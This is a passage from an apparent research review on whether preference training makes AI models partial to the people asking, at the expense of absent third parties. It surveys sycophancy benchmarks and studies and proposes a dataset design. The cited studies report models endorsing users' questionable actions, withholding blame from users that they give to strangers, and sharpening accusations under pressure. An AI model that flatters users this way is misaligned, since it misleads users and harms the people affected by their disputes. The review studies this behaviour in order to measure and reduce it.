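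The grader also adds noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models regrade pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The original grader agreed with them about which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were tied, in only 54% and 61% of cases. Such random errors tend to shrink a measured margin toward zero. If they halve the margin, a study needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it.

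Even a precise result for this group would measure agreement with the asker's claim, not partiality.

### What more data would not fix

A larger dataset collected in the same way would narrow these intervals but would not show why raters chose as they did. In the human-rated datasets, the rater was usually the asker or someone playing the asker's part. Even in Community Alignment, where some conversations began with a set prompt, the raters wrote all the follow-up messages.

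*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that when people write their own prompts, whatever leads someone to ask a question can also influence which answer she likes. For example, a medical expert asks about more specialised subjects than other people do and also prefers more technical answers. A reward model can't easily distinguish technical answers that suit the subject from those that only suit the expert.

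People who ask for a letter complaining to the landlord about a flatmate may be angrier than people who have already talked to their flatmates, and so may prefer harsher letters. Raters in general might choose differently between the same letters. The asker also knows things that she left out of the prompt. If her flatmate has ignored five polite requests, she may reject the gentler letter because she knows it won't work, and her choice would look like partiality to anyone who read only the prompt.

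Askers have a stake in the response and hired raters don't, but neither group includes the person affected, such as the flatmate a complaint letter is about. Suppose 59% of askers prefer a one-sided letter and 90% of the people complained about would prefer a fairer one. A dataset of askers' choices would show a majority for the one-sided letter, but if askers and the people complained about voted in equal numbers, 65.5% would choose the fairer one. An equal vote isn't necessarily the right standard, since some complaints deserve to succeed, but preference data can't show how much these two groups disagree.

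Tone and length are another problem because they vary with partiality. A letter that includes the flatmate's side is usually longer and less forceful than one that leaves it out. Suppose raters don't care about the flatmate but choose the firmer of two letters 60% of the time, and the one-sided letter is firmer in 80% of pairs. Raters then choose the one-sided letter 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, a 12-point margin that comes entirely from their preference for firmness. More data would make the estimate of this margin more precise but would not remove the bias.

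The error could also go the other way. If raters like thorough answers, they could prefer a letter that mentions the flatmate's side just because it is longer, and the data would make them look fairer than they are.

In principle, a researcher can separate the two by looking at pairs in which the one-sided letter is gentler. In this example, those are 20% of the contrast pairs, so a dataset with 150 contrast pairs would have only 30 of them. With 30 pairs, the margin of error on the one-sided letter's win rate would be about 18 percentage points.

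Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such overlap matters for reward models. They varied the correlation between UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction following in the training data. They then tested the models on pairs where the relationship was reversed, so that more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% for models trained without a correlation to 57.8% for those trained with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, it fell by less than two points.

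In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between these qualities is 0.63. They conflict in the reference letter, because the version that best follows the manager's instructions leaves out the missed deadlines. A reward model could therefore do well on ordinary UltraFeedback prompts but badly on the manager's request.

The problem is worse in HH-RLHF. Raters judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and red-team requests for harm, so they judged hardly any ordinary requests with a possible victim in mind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined this gap using a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels that scored each pair by both standards. When the training data paired each type of prompt only with its original standard, all three of their reward models had an accuracy of just under 55% on the missing combinations, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the training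 data included more of these combinations.

For a conflict request, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF therefore has to extrapolate from examples of ordinary help and robbery. It will still score each letter, but wrong scores would barely lower its overall accuracy. If 150 of 50,000 comparisons are contrast pairs for conflict requests, a model that ranks all of them backwards loses at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

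Training can then magnify the mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that optimising an assistant against a reward model shifts it toward answers with high predicted scores, including kinds that were rare or absent in the preference data. Some of those scores are high only because the reward model misjudges the answers. An assistant could therefore learn to write letters more one-sided than any the raters saw, even if its reward model is accurate on the answers they compared.

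### What the results do and do not imply

The audits found no clear preference for one-sided answers, but human feedback may still reward partiality. The US group with contested moral claims can't rule out a margin of 12 points or more. Cheng and colleagues' finding about whether an answer accepts the asker's framing is more precise. Their difference of −1 point comes from 1,445 advice questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points at most, but it is an average over all kinds of advice. If a third of the questions were conflict requests with a margin of +6 points and the rest had a margin of −4.5, the average would still be −1.

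Raters in some of the datasets prefer agreeable and sympathetic answers, which makes it more plausible that feedback rewards partiality. This preference does not show that it does, because the preference could have arisen entirely from requests that affect nobody else, or from answers that comfort the asker while treating the other person well.

Either conclusion would need enough contrast pairs whose answers differ in little besides their treatment of the absent person.

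### Whether rarity, transfer or pooling removes the problem

For a developer who cares only about average user ratings, rare conflict requests matter little, because a change that affects 0.5% of requests will barely move the average. But that average leaves out the third parties who are harmed, and requests that are rare in a dataset may still be common in use.

Assistants surely carry some general habits, such as honesty or consideration, from common prompts to rare ones, or reward models would be useless on any prompt they hadn't seen. But choices on common prompts fit more than one habit, such as "help the asker" and "help the asker unless someone else would be harmed more than the asker is helped". A rater will make the same choice about a bedtime routine however much weight she gives to absent people, so even a million such choices would not reveal that weight.

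An assistant may still be considerate in disputes because its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness. If so, its behaviour would be little evidence of what raters reward.

Pooling the datasets is the most practical suggestion, and it increases the sample size. HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and Arena's 2025 release together have about 570,000 comparisons. If 1% involved conflict requests and 30% of those were contrast pairs, the pool would contain about 1,700 usable comparisons, enough to detect a margin of about 7 points. This estimate is optimistic because more than 40,000 of the comparisons come from red-team conversations, which contain mostly harmful requests.

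Pooling the datasets would give a result that is hard to interpret, because they differ in who rated the answers and why. For example, Arena's raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's did not. An average of the two would describe neither group and would depend heavily on how much data each dataset contributes. Pooling also would not remove any confounding between tone and partiality that the datasets share.

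Even the choice of what to count can change a pooled figure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report an overall margin of +5.5 points across their three datasets, in which Community Alignment supplies 32,891 of the 63,710 pairs. Those pairs come from only 10,964 choices. If each choice counted once instead of three times, the same ratings would give an overall margin of about +7.6 points. More broadly, Liu and colleagues point out that when raters differ, researchers must decide whose preferences to estimate before fitting a model. For conflict requests, researchers would also have to decide whether to include the preferences of the people affected by the answers.

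## Experiments that test how an absent person's interests are treated

Instead of searching a dataset for conflicts, researchers can write a dispute in which someone absent has something to lose, present it to a model or a person, and vary the answer or the way the story is told. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly to study sycophancy. Their results bear on three easily confused claims: that assistants side with askers, that askers like this, and that training on preferences causes it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an assistant might side with askers because it learned from many one-sided accounts of quarrels, even if no rater rewarded it for taking the asker's side.

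Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether assistants side with the person asking and whether that person likes it. The figures here come from the preprint; the paper appeared in *Science* in 2026.

### Advice, verdicts and problematic actions

The team first ran 11 models on three collections of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general advice questions. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers say who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, the top comment blamed the poster. The third contained more than 6,300 sentences, taken from an advice forum, in which people mention doing something questionable, such as deceiving someone.

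For the advice questions and the questionable actions, GPT-4o checked whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the asker had done. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 47% higher, which appears to mean percentage points and would put it at about 86%. On the questionable actions, the models' rate was 47%. For the Reddit posts, the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, and they said the poster wasn't at fault 51% of the time.

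The endorsement rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which were most of the answers. For a typical model, only 1,432 answers about questionable actions counted. If 47% of those were endorsements, the model explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the actions in the collection. Cheng and colleagues report that when they counted the omitted answers in other ways, models still endorsed actions far more often than humans did.

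The questionable actions also include self-harm and irresponsibility, which may affect only the asker. The Reddit posts are more relevant because each involves another person. The outsiders who judged these posts heard only the poster's side, which the poster could tell favourably, and they still blamed the poster. This makes their verdicts more convincing than if they had sided with the poster.

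### Effects on the asker's side of a conflict

In the second study, 804 people each imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts about disputes over extended family, shared housing, care of children or relatives, and social expectations. The top comment on each post had blamed the author, while GPT-4o had said the author was not at fault. Participants read either GPT-4o's answer or a version in the same style that blamed the author.

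In the third study, 800 participants each recalled a dispute from their own life, such as one about excluding someone or meddling in someone's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated themselves and the assistant. The table compares those who got the affirming assistant with those who got the critical one. Percentages are relative to the critical group's average, and points are on a scale from 1 to 7.

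| Rating | Hypothetical conflicts | Own conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% (2.04 points) | +25% (1.04 points) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% (1.45 points) | −10% (0.49 points) |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the assistant's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

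Willingness to repair combined three statements: that the participant should apologise, should do something to make things better, and should change some of their own behaviour. Of the measures in these studies, it is the closest to the absent person's interests, because that person would receive the apology. The researchers also found that the affirming assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

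These results measure only intentions. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, and nobody asked the other people what they wanted. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. A participant whose friend had treated her badly might have been right not to apologise, and an assistant that called her conduct unacceptable could have talked her into apologising. The drop in willingness to repair is therefore usually bad for the other person, but not always unfair.

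### What askers liked

The higher ratings are direct evidence that people like an assistant that takes their side, though the effect is moderate. In the live chat, the difference in perceived quality was 0.46 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the affirming group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. This happens to match how often the more agreeable answer won in Chatbot Arena when the two answers differed in agreeableness, but Arena visitors compare two answers, while these participants each used only one assistant.

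The study had no neutral assistant, so it is unclear whether participants were drawn to affirmation or put off by criticism. It is also unclear which of the two changed their willingness to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing an affirming assistant with an impartial one that presents several perspectives. Two of its studies add an assistant that challenges the user.

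An assistant that condemns the asker is also a poor proxy for one that is fair to someone else. In the reference-letter example, neither answer criticises the manager, so a preference for affirmation over condemnation doesn't show which letter she would choose.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, came closer to that choice by having language models rewrite replies that told a Reddit poster she was in the wrong. The rewrites acknowledged her point of view but kept the verdict. Two hundred participants each compared originals and rewrites for five posts. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. Rewriting model-written replies, which were presumably more polite to begin with, added only 0.13 points.

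Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong showed the same overall pattern. They preferred the considerate reply without needing it to take her side. An answer that is fair to a flatmate could therefore win a comparison if it is also kind to the asker, and a blunt one could lose for reasons unrelated to the flatmate. However, these participants were judging other people's conflicts, and might have been less generous about criticism of themselves.

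The rewriting also exposed a problem with the usual measures of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues scored each human reply for validation, indirectness, acceptance of the poster's framing and positivity. The rewritten replies scored as much more sycophantic, even though 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. An assistant can therefore score high on these measures and still tell the asker that she owes someone an apology.

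### Perspective swaps

A model that clears a poster whom Reddit blamed may be taking her side, or it may have more lenient standards than Reddit. A perspective swap tests which explanation fits by having the other party tell the story. ELEPHANT, the benchmark behind the earlier audit of advice questions, includes 1,591 paired versions of conflicts for this test. Yang and colleagues explain that each pair consists of a post whose author Reddit cleared and a retelling from the other person's perspective. The model judges separately whether the narrator of each version was at fault.

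Suppose the asker complains about her flatmate's mess, Reddit clears her, and the second version has the flatmate describe the same quarrel. The possible pairs of verdicts are:

| Asker tells the story | Flatmate tells the story | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Asker cleared | Flatmate blamed | A consistent judgement that agrees with Reddit |
| Asker blamed | Flatmate cleared | A consistent judgement that disagrees with Reddit |
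| Asker cleared | Flatmate cleared | The verdict goes to whoever is speaking |
| Asker blamed | Flatmate blamed | The model is hard on whoever is speaking |

ELEPHANT counts a model's responses to a pair of opposing accounts as sycophantic if the model clears both tellers of blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) summarize this research in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* and report that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

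This is some of the best evidence that models side with askers, because the researchers don't need to know who was right. Reddit users may have cleared the first teller only because she told the story well, but a model that clears both tellers is still inconsistent if one of them must be at fault. Clearing both is consistent if nobody did anything wrong, but the test doesn't offer that verdict, although Reddit does.

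A swap also can't fully separate siding with the teller from leniency. Suppose a model ignores the details and clears any person it is asked about 70% of the time. It would clear both tellers in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, close to the reported result, even though it treats users the same as anyone else. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare the model's judgement of a user with its judgement of the same person when someone else is asking.

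### The same conduct by a user and by a stranger

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, made that comparison with 200 unedited r/AmITheAsshole posts and seven models. In one condition, they asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, using five versions of the instruction and taking the majority verdict. In the other, they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. The table shows results for three of the models. The last column is calculated from the others.

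| Model | Blamed the narrator | Withheld that blame from the user | Blamed the user after clearing the narrator | Blamed the user overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% | 48% |

Llama, for example, blamed 175 of the 200 narrators when they were presented as strangers, but withheld the criticism in about 81 of those cases when the narrator was the user. The reverse happened only once. General leniency can't explain this gap, because Llama criticized the same conduct in strangers.

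Part of the gap may come from the instructions, since only one condition explicitly asked for comments on the narrator's actions. But posts on this forum usually ask for a verdict, so the user's version usually included such a request too. The model may also have withheld criticism without endorsing the user's actions, by changing the subject or offering sympathy. Those responses would still give the user no reason to reconsider how she treated someone.

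In one post, the absent person is a defendant who was sent to prison for 18 years. A juror recognised him as a man who had been a jerk at college, said nothing, and pushed the other jurors toward the verdict. When a model was asked about the juror as the post's narrator, it called the conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, it gently mentioned that jurors should be impartial. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

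Li and colleagues tested seven such emotional notes. Across the models, loneliness increased the rate of withheld blame by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Sympathy for a suffering user may explain some of this, but not the effect of joy. Any information about a user's feelings might make her more prominent in the model's judgement. The absent defendant or flatmate gets no such help, because the model isn't told how they feel.

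Rewriting posts can change the verdict too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model rewrite 2,939 posts in a neutral first-person or third-person voice, without the forum's jargon. When four other models judged the posts, the rewriting changed the verdict in 24.3% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed it in 7.5%, about as often as the verdict changed when the models judged the same post again. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

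The 24.3% combines both voices and counts any change among five verdicts, so it measures instability more than partiality. Some of the other edits suggest that models don't believe everything a narrator says. Adding a line in which the narrator insisted she had done nothing wrong often made the models blame her more. Admitting to similar behaviour in the past also made them blame her more.

The format of the question mattered even more. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions, changed many judgements, and verdicts matched across structured formats only 67.6% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that models cleared the poster on 51% of Reddit posts, but this figure partly reflects a format that allowed only a one-word verdict.

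*What Did They Mean?* (2026) also compares first-person and third-person accounts, but with only 72 answers. Its largest contrast was in stories about teachers and students, where answers aligned with the teller in four of nine first-person cases and none of nine third-person cases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, before correcting for the choice of the largest of several contrasts.

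### Complaints and accusations

In conflict requests, the asker usually wants something written or done rather than a verdict. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these requests in a benchmark of conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. In its main example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects that he did it on purpose, and asks for a draft complaint. A good draft describes the delay and its effects. A draft that calls the colleague malicious breaks a rule that praise and blame must match the evidence, and one that demands his dismissal breaks a rule that actions must be proportionate.

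Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and the user presses harder if the assistant resists. Across eight models from 2026, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The assistants broke the rule about praise and blame in 16% of conversations on average. Some of those failures were probably flattery of the user, which doesn't necessarily hurt anyone else, so the share of conversations with an unfair accusation is probably lower.

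Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. For example, an assistant may begin with a fair complaint about a colleague and make it harsher when the user insists. A comparison of two opening answers would miss this change. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends.

These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. Their rules also concern evidence, not the balance of interests. The email asking a small supplier to wait 60 days for payment could follow every rule, since it needn't contain any accusation or exaggeration, but he would still be short of money for an extra month.

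The benchmark does show that making a model fairer to the colleague can make it treat the user worse if a developer does it clumsily. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its sycophantic failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings and circumstances from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophantic failures to 24.9% without making the other kind more common. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

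### How much preference training could explain

Cheng and colleagues found that users rate affirming answers highly, and they argue that training on such ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic. They didn't test this by training a model on the ratings. Checkpoint tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that preferences play a smaller role, since the models were already about as sycophantic after fine-tuning on example answers as they were after preference training. The table shows the change on each benchmark during preference training, in percentage points.

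| What the benchmark measures | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Social sycophancy in advice (ELEPHANT) | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The nine changes average only +0.3 points. The largest increase was Tülu 3's, from 84.8% to 92.0% on a benchmark where 50% would mean no tendency to agree with the user. Preference training therefore accounts for about 17% of the model's final sycophancy, measured as the excess over 50%, and earlier stages account for the rest. OLMo 3's score on the same benchmark rose by 11.7 points after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

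The preference data leaned toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly the training examples showed it. In all three model families, the preferred answers showed the pattern more strongly on average than the rejected ones. But in two of the three families, the fine-tuning examples showed it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

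Preference data can explain only a small part of the sycophancy that the benchmarks measure in these three models, though it could play a larger role in others. All three are small, and companies rarely release the checkpoints needed to repeat the test on their leading assistants. Tülu's preference mixture also draws on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people.

None of the nine comparisons measures partiality, meaning whether a model gives an absent person's interests less weight. A model could become less willing to abandon a correct medical answer while writing more one-sided letters to landlords. If conflict requests are as scarce in these models' preference data as they seem to be in the public datasets, the preference stage offered little opportunity to teach or correct partiality in disputes. A dataset with thousands of contrast pairs might increase or reduce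 partiality much more.

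## How to build a dataset of such requests

Researchers could write contrast pairs themselves instead of looking for them in existing data. No published preference dataset seems to do this for absent third parties, so the design here is a proposal. Several of its parts have precedents in other research, but the rest are untested. Any number without a named source is illustrative.

### Where the prompts could come from

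| Source | Realism | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | High, because people wanted the answer | High, because conflict requests are rare | Reflects one service's users |
| Participants' own conflicts | High | Moderate | Leaves out disputes that people would rather not describe |
| Forum posts | Real conflicts, but the writer wants a verdict | Low | Favours dramatic quarrels |
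| Text written by a language model | Low | Very low | Repeats the model's idea of a quarrel |

If 0.5% of WildChat's million conversations contained a conflict request, there would be about 5,000 such conversations, but finding them would require searching the dataset. Posts from r/AmITheAsshole are easier to collect, but most would need an added request, such as asking for a message to send to the other person.

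PRISM's values brief suggests that people will write about their own lives when a researcher asks them to. A narrower brief could ask for a recent situation in which they wanted help and another person would have wanted a different outcome. *ASIDE* (2026) collected both partners' accounts of a real conflict, and the couple then watched a theatrical replay of it. One participant discovered a misunderstanding in a conflict that the couple had considered resolved ten days earlier. Even an honest asker may therefore leave out the other person's side because she doesn't know it.

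The best compromise is probably to start from participants' accounts, pay writers to turn them into requests about fictional people, and use a language model only to produce variants. The variants would differ in four features:

| Feature | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Minor; serious | A flatmate's dirty pans; a flatmate's tenancy |
| Relationship | Close; work or neighbourhood; commercial | A brother; a colleague; a supplier |
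| Absent party | One person; a group; an animal | The next employer; a shelter's future residents; a dog left alone all day |
| Visibility | Described in the prompt; only foreseeable | A supplier who is short of cash; a payment email that says nothing about him |

These features give 36 combinations, though some, such as a commercial relationship with an animal, are hard to fill.

### What SycoDrift got right and wrong

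Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined features in this way to build SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into sycophantic agreement. The messages cover every combination of five kinds of claim, seven pressure tactics, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement, with 14–16 messages for each of the 210 combinations.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the messages. For each one, it received a cell and a synthetic persona, and had to express a false, harmful or distorted claim in that persona's voice. In one example, a student has built a college essay around a doubtful statistic about campus housing. The application is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach.

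Automated checks confirmed that the messages covered the cells, but not that they matched their labels, so the team had two other models audit one message from each cell without seeing the intended tactic. Both models found the tactic at least weakly present in 75.7% of the 210 messages, clear in 51.9%, and dominant in only 23.3%.

Some of this reflects disagreement among the judges, who agreed with each other on the dominant tactic only 44.8% of the time. But the results also clearly varied by tactic. Appeals to social authority were dominant in 63.3% of the messages meant to use them, while persistence was dominant in none, perhaps because it is hard to persist in a single message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the labels as a way to balance the set, not as proof that each tactic was isolated. Their main comparisons reuse the same message in different contexts, so overlap between tactics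 affects them little.

In a dataset of conflict requests, the labels need to match what readers see in the prompts. A writer might label a prompt "serious harm to a colleague" when readers mainly notice how upset the asker is. Before accepting a prompt, the team should show it without its labels to other people and ask them who could lose and how much.

SycoDrift also contains no valid claims, so an assistant that challenged every message would never score as inappropriately agreeable. A dataset of conflict requests needs controls to avoid a similar gap, and the most useful ones would keep the absent person but remove the conflict, as in the request for a toast at a sister's wedding. If raters in different roles disagree about the toast as much as they disagree about a complaint, the disagreement isn't about competing interests.

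The dataset should also control for the asker's tone. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Raters might also respond to an asker's anger, so an angry tone shouldn't be more common in the serious disputes than in the minor ones.

### Writing the answers

Each conflict request would get two answers, one that leans toward the asker and one that gives the absent party more weight. Both must do what the asker requested, and they should match in length, warmth and accuracy. The two reference letters in the opening example wouldn't meet this standard, because only letter B comes with a note to the manager. Letter A would need a note too, perhaps about whom to address the letter to. The letter itself could leave out the missed deadlines but not claim that the employee met them.

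The two versions are hard to match in length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a complete answer is rarely succinct, and a complaint that mentions the flatmate's side has more to cover. The writer can fill the same space in the asker-leaning version with another point in the asker's favour.

Firmness is easier to balance across the whole dataset than within each pair. If the asker-leaning letter is firmer in exactly half the pairs, a preference for firm letters gives asker-leaning letters no overall advantage.

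The two answers in a contrast pair should differ in something that would matter to the absent party, such as what a complaint letter requests or which facts it includes. Adding "maybe" to an accusation isn't enough, because a letter that says a flatmate "may be lazy" still asks the landlord to act against him. In *What Did They Mean?*, 63 of 72 model answers about ambiguous social situations hedged their wording but were still organised around one favoured interpretation.

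Five people who don't know the purpose of the study could judge which answer in each pair is warmer, which is more accurate and which leaves the absent party better off. Across the dataset, their choices for warmth and accuracy should split about evenly between the answers meant to be better for the absent party and the others. For the absent party, all five should pick the intended answer, which would happen by chance in about one pair in 32.

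A language model would be cheaper but could make systematic mistakes. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used flagged inappropriate agreement every time it disagreed with the majority of their three human annotators, who had found none. A model with the same tendency might approve pairs whose answers seem equally fair to human readers.

### Who rates them

The central idea is to show the same pair of responses to raters in different positions. Some would judge it as the asker, some as the absent party and some as uninvolved observers. A fourth group would know only that they are equally likely to turn out to be the asker or the absent party. When the absent party is an animal or a large group, a rater could act as its guardian or representative.

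Assigned roles can change people's judgement even when everyone has the same information. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a traffic accident and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 claim. Both then guessed what a judge had awarded, which was $30,560, with a reward for accuracy. In the 26 pairs given no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'.

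Imagining a role can be enough to change how people judge an act. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, about 210 people read about an act of incivility and imagined themselves as either the perpetrator or the victim. The imagined perpetrators judged the act 0.39 standard deviations more favourably than the imagined victims did.

Raters should learn their role before they see the prompt, as a real asker would, because the timing matters. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an experiment by Babcock's group and confirmed that negotiators settle less often if they learn their role before reading the case rather than after, though the effect was much smaller than in the original.

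Raters should also keep the same role throughout a dispute. Spamann (2024) found that law students acting as advocates became biased after 40 minutes or less with a case. Spamann also notes from earlier research that this bias can outlast the role, so a rater who has just played the asker would make a poor observer of the same dispute.

Telling people to be fair doesn't reliably make them neutral. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) describe an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either the university or the student, and favoured their own side despite instructions to be fair and objective. Observers may not be neutral either. According to *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, people who witness an unfair act can identify with the perpetrator or the victim. Dataset builders could ask observers at the end of the session whose position they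 had imagined.

The group that doesn't know its role has a precedent in AI research. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 people, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know their own place in society. Participants played a tree-harvesting game from a good or bad starting position and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the group's total harvest.

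In four of the studies, people who didn't yet know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In a study of 890 people, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. For example, if 50% of those who knew their position chose it, 72% of those who didn't would. Attitudes to risk explained little of the choice and mentions of fairness explained much more, so people weren't simply insuring themselves against a bad position.

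The exception was a study of 235 people that labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant difference. The effect may therefore depend on words that bring fairness to mind. Weidinger and colleagues also studied general principles, which may be easier to judge impartially than a quarrel over a kitchen.

Suppose 65% of askers choose the asker-leaning answer, along with 55% of observers, 30% of absent parties and 48% of people who don't know their role. The gaps would then be:

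| Comparison | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Askers minus observers | 10 points | How much support a personal stake adds |
| Observers minus absent parties | 25 points | How much support disappears when the rater bears the cost |
| Askers minus absent parties | 35 points | The full effect of being on one side or the other |
| Observers minus people who don't know their role | 7 points | Whether uninvolved people favour the asker more than people who could end up on either side |

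Most of the existing human-rated datasets provide only something like the 65%.

People who only imagine being the asker have nothing at stake, so these gaps could be smaller than in real disputes. Babcock's students earned points toward a course grade, and participants in the harvesting game also had incentives. For some disputes about money, the researchers could pay raters a bonus that depends on their role and the answer they choose.

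Language models would be a doubtful substitute for raters in these roles. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change their own mind with their judgments of its effect on someone else, and found that all the models moved toward predicting no persuasion when they judged for a third party. A gap between a model "asker" and a model "observer" might therefore reflect a tendency of the model rather than the effect of having a stake.

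### What to ask the raters

Small changes to the question or screen can alter the preferences people express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare two routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. When the screen showed a score for each route, people's choices followed that score more closely, even though nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate the score had a similar effect.

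Changing only the question had weaker effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices toward the path with better immediate outcomes, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them toward the path that reflected better decision-making. With only nine people per question, the experiment could have missed modest effects. In a version where chance affected the route, one question significantly shifted choices toward a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

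*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. In two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the average ratings differed by a mean of 17.7 points. Only one of the differences was significant, so the survey is a reason to watch for wording effects but not a reliable estimate of their size.

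Every group should see the same question, such as "Which answer do you prefer?" A random subset of each group could see "Which answer should the assistant give?" instead, to show how much the wording matters. The groups also need to be told the same thing about what the data is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they thought their answers would train an AI system.

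Raters should first give their overall preference, with an option for no preference. They would then say how each answer affects the asker and the absent party, and give a reason. Reversing this order could change the result, because a rater who has just described how a letter hurts the asker's flatmate may no longer choose as an ordinary user would. When Babcock and colleagues had 23 other pairs of students list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between plaintiffs and defendants shrank to $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% otherwise.

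The ratings of effects make it possible to estimate w, the weight that raters give the absent party when the asker's weight is 1. If Δs is the difference between the answers' effects on the asker and Δo is the difference for the absent party, a simple model is:

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·Δs + b·Δo))), with w = b/a

Suppose the raters' choices give a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, so w is 0.5. In the earlier example, letter A is better for the manager by 1 and worse for the next employer by 3. The weighted sum in the exponent is 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.3, so the model predicts that 43% of raters will choose letter A. To estimate a and b separately, the dataset needs some pairs where a small gain for the asker greatly harms the other person and some where a large gain does little harm.

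One group of people should rate the effects and another should make the choices. Otherwise, someone who likes letter A may convince herself that it hardly hurts the next employer. Even then, w depends on a 3 for the manager being equal to a 3 for the employer, which no rating scale can guarantee.

### Swapping the asker

A perspective swap can test for partiality without a scale for comparing people's gains. Suppose two flatmates share an electricity bill. One works from home, and the other spends half of each week away. In one version of the request, the first flatmate asks for a message proposing how to split the bill, and in the other version the second flatmate asks. The facts are the same in both versions, and in both, one answer proposes an equal split and the other proposes a split by days spent at home.

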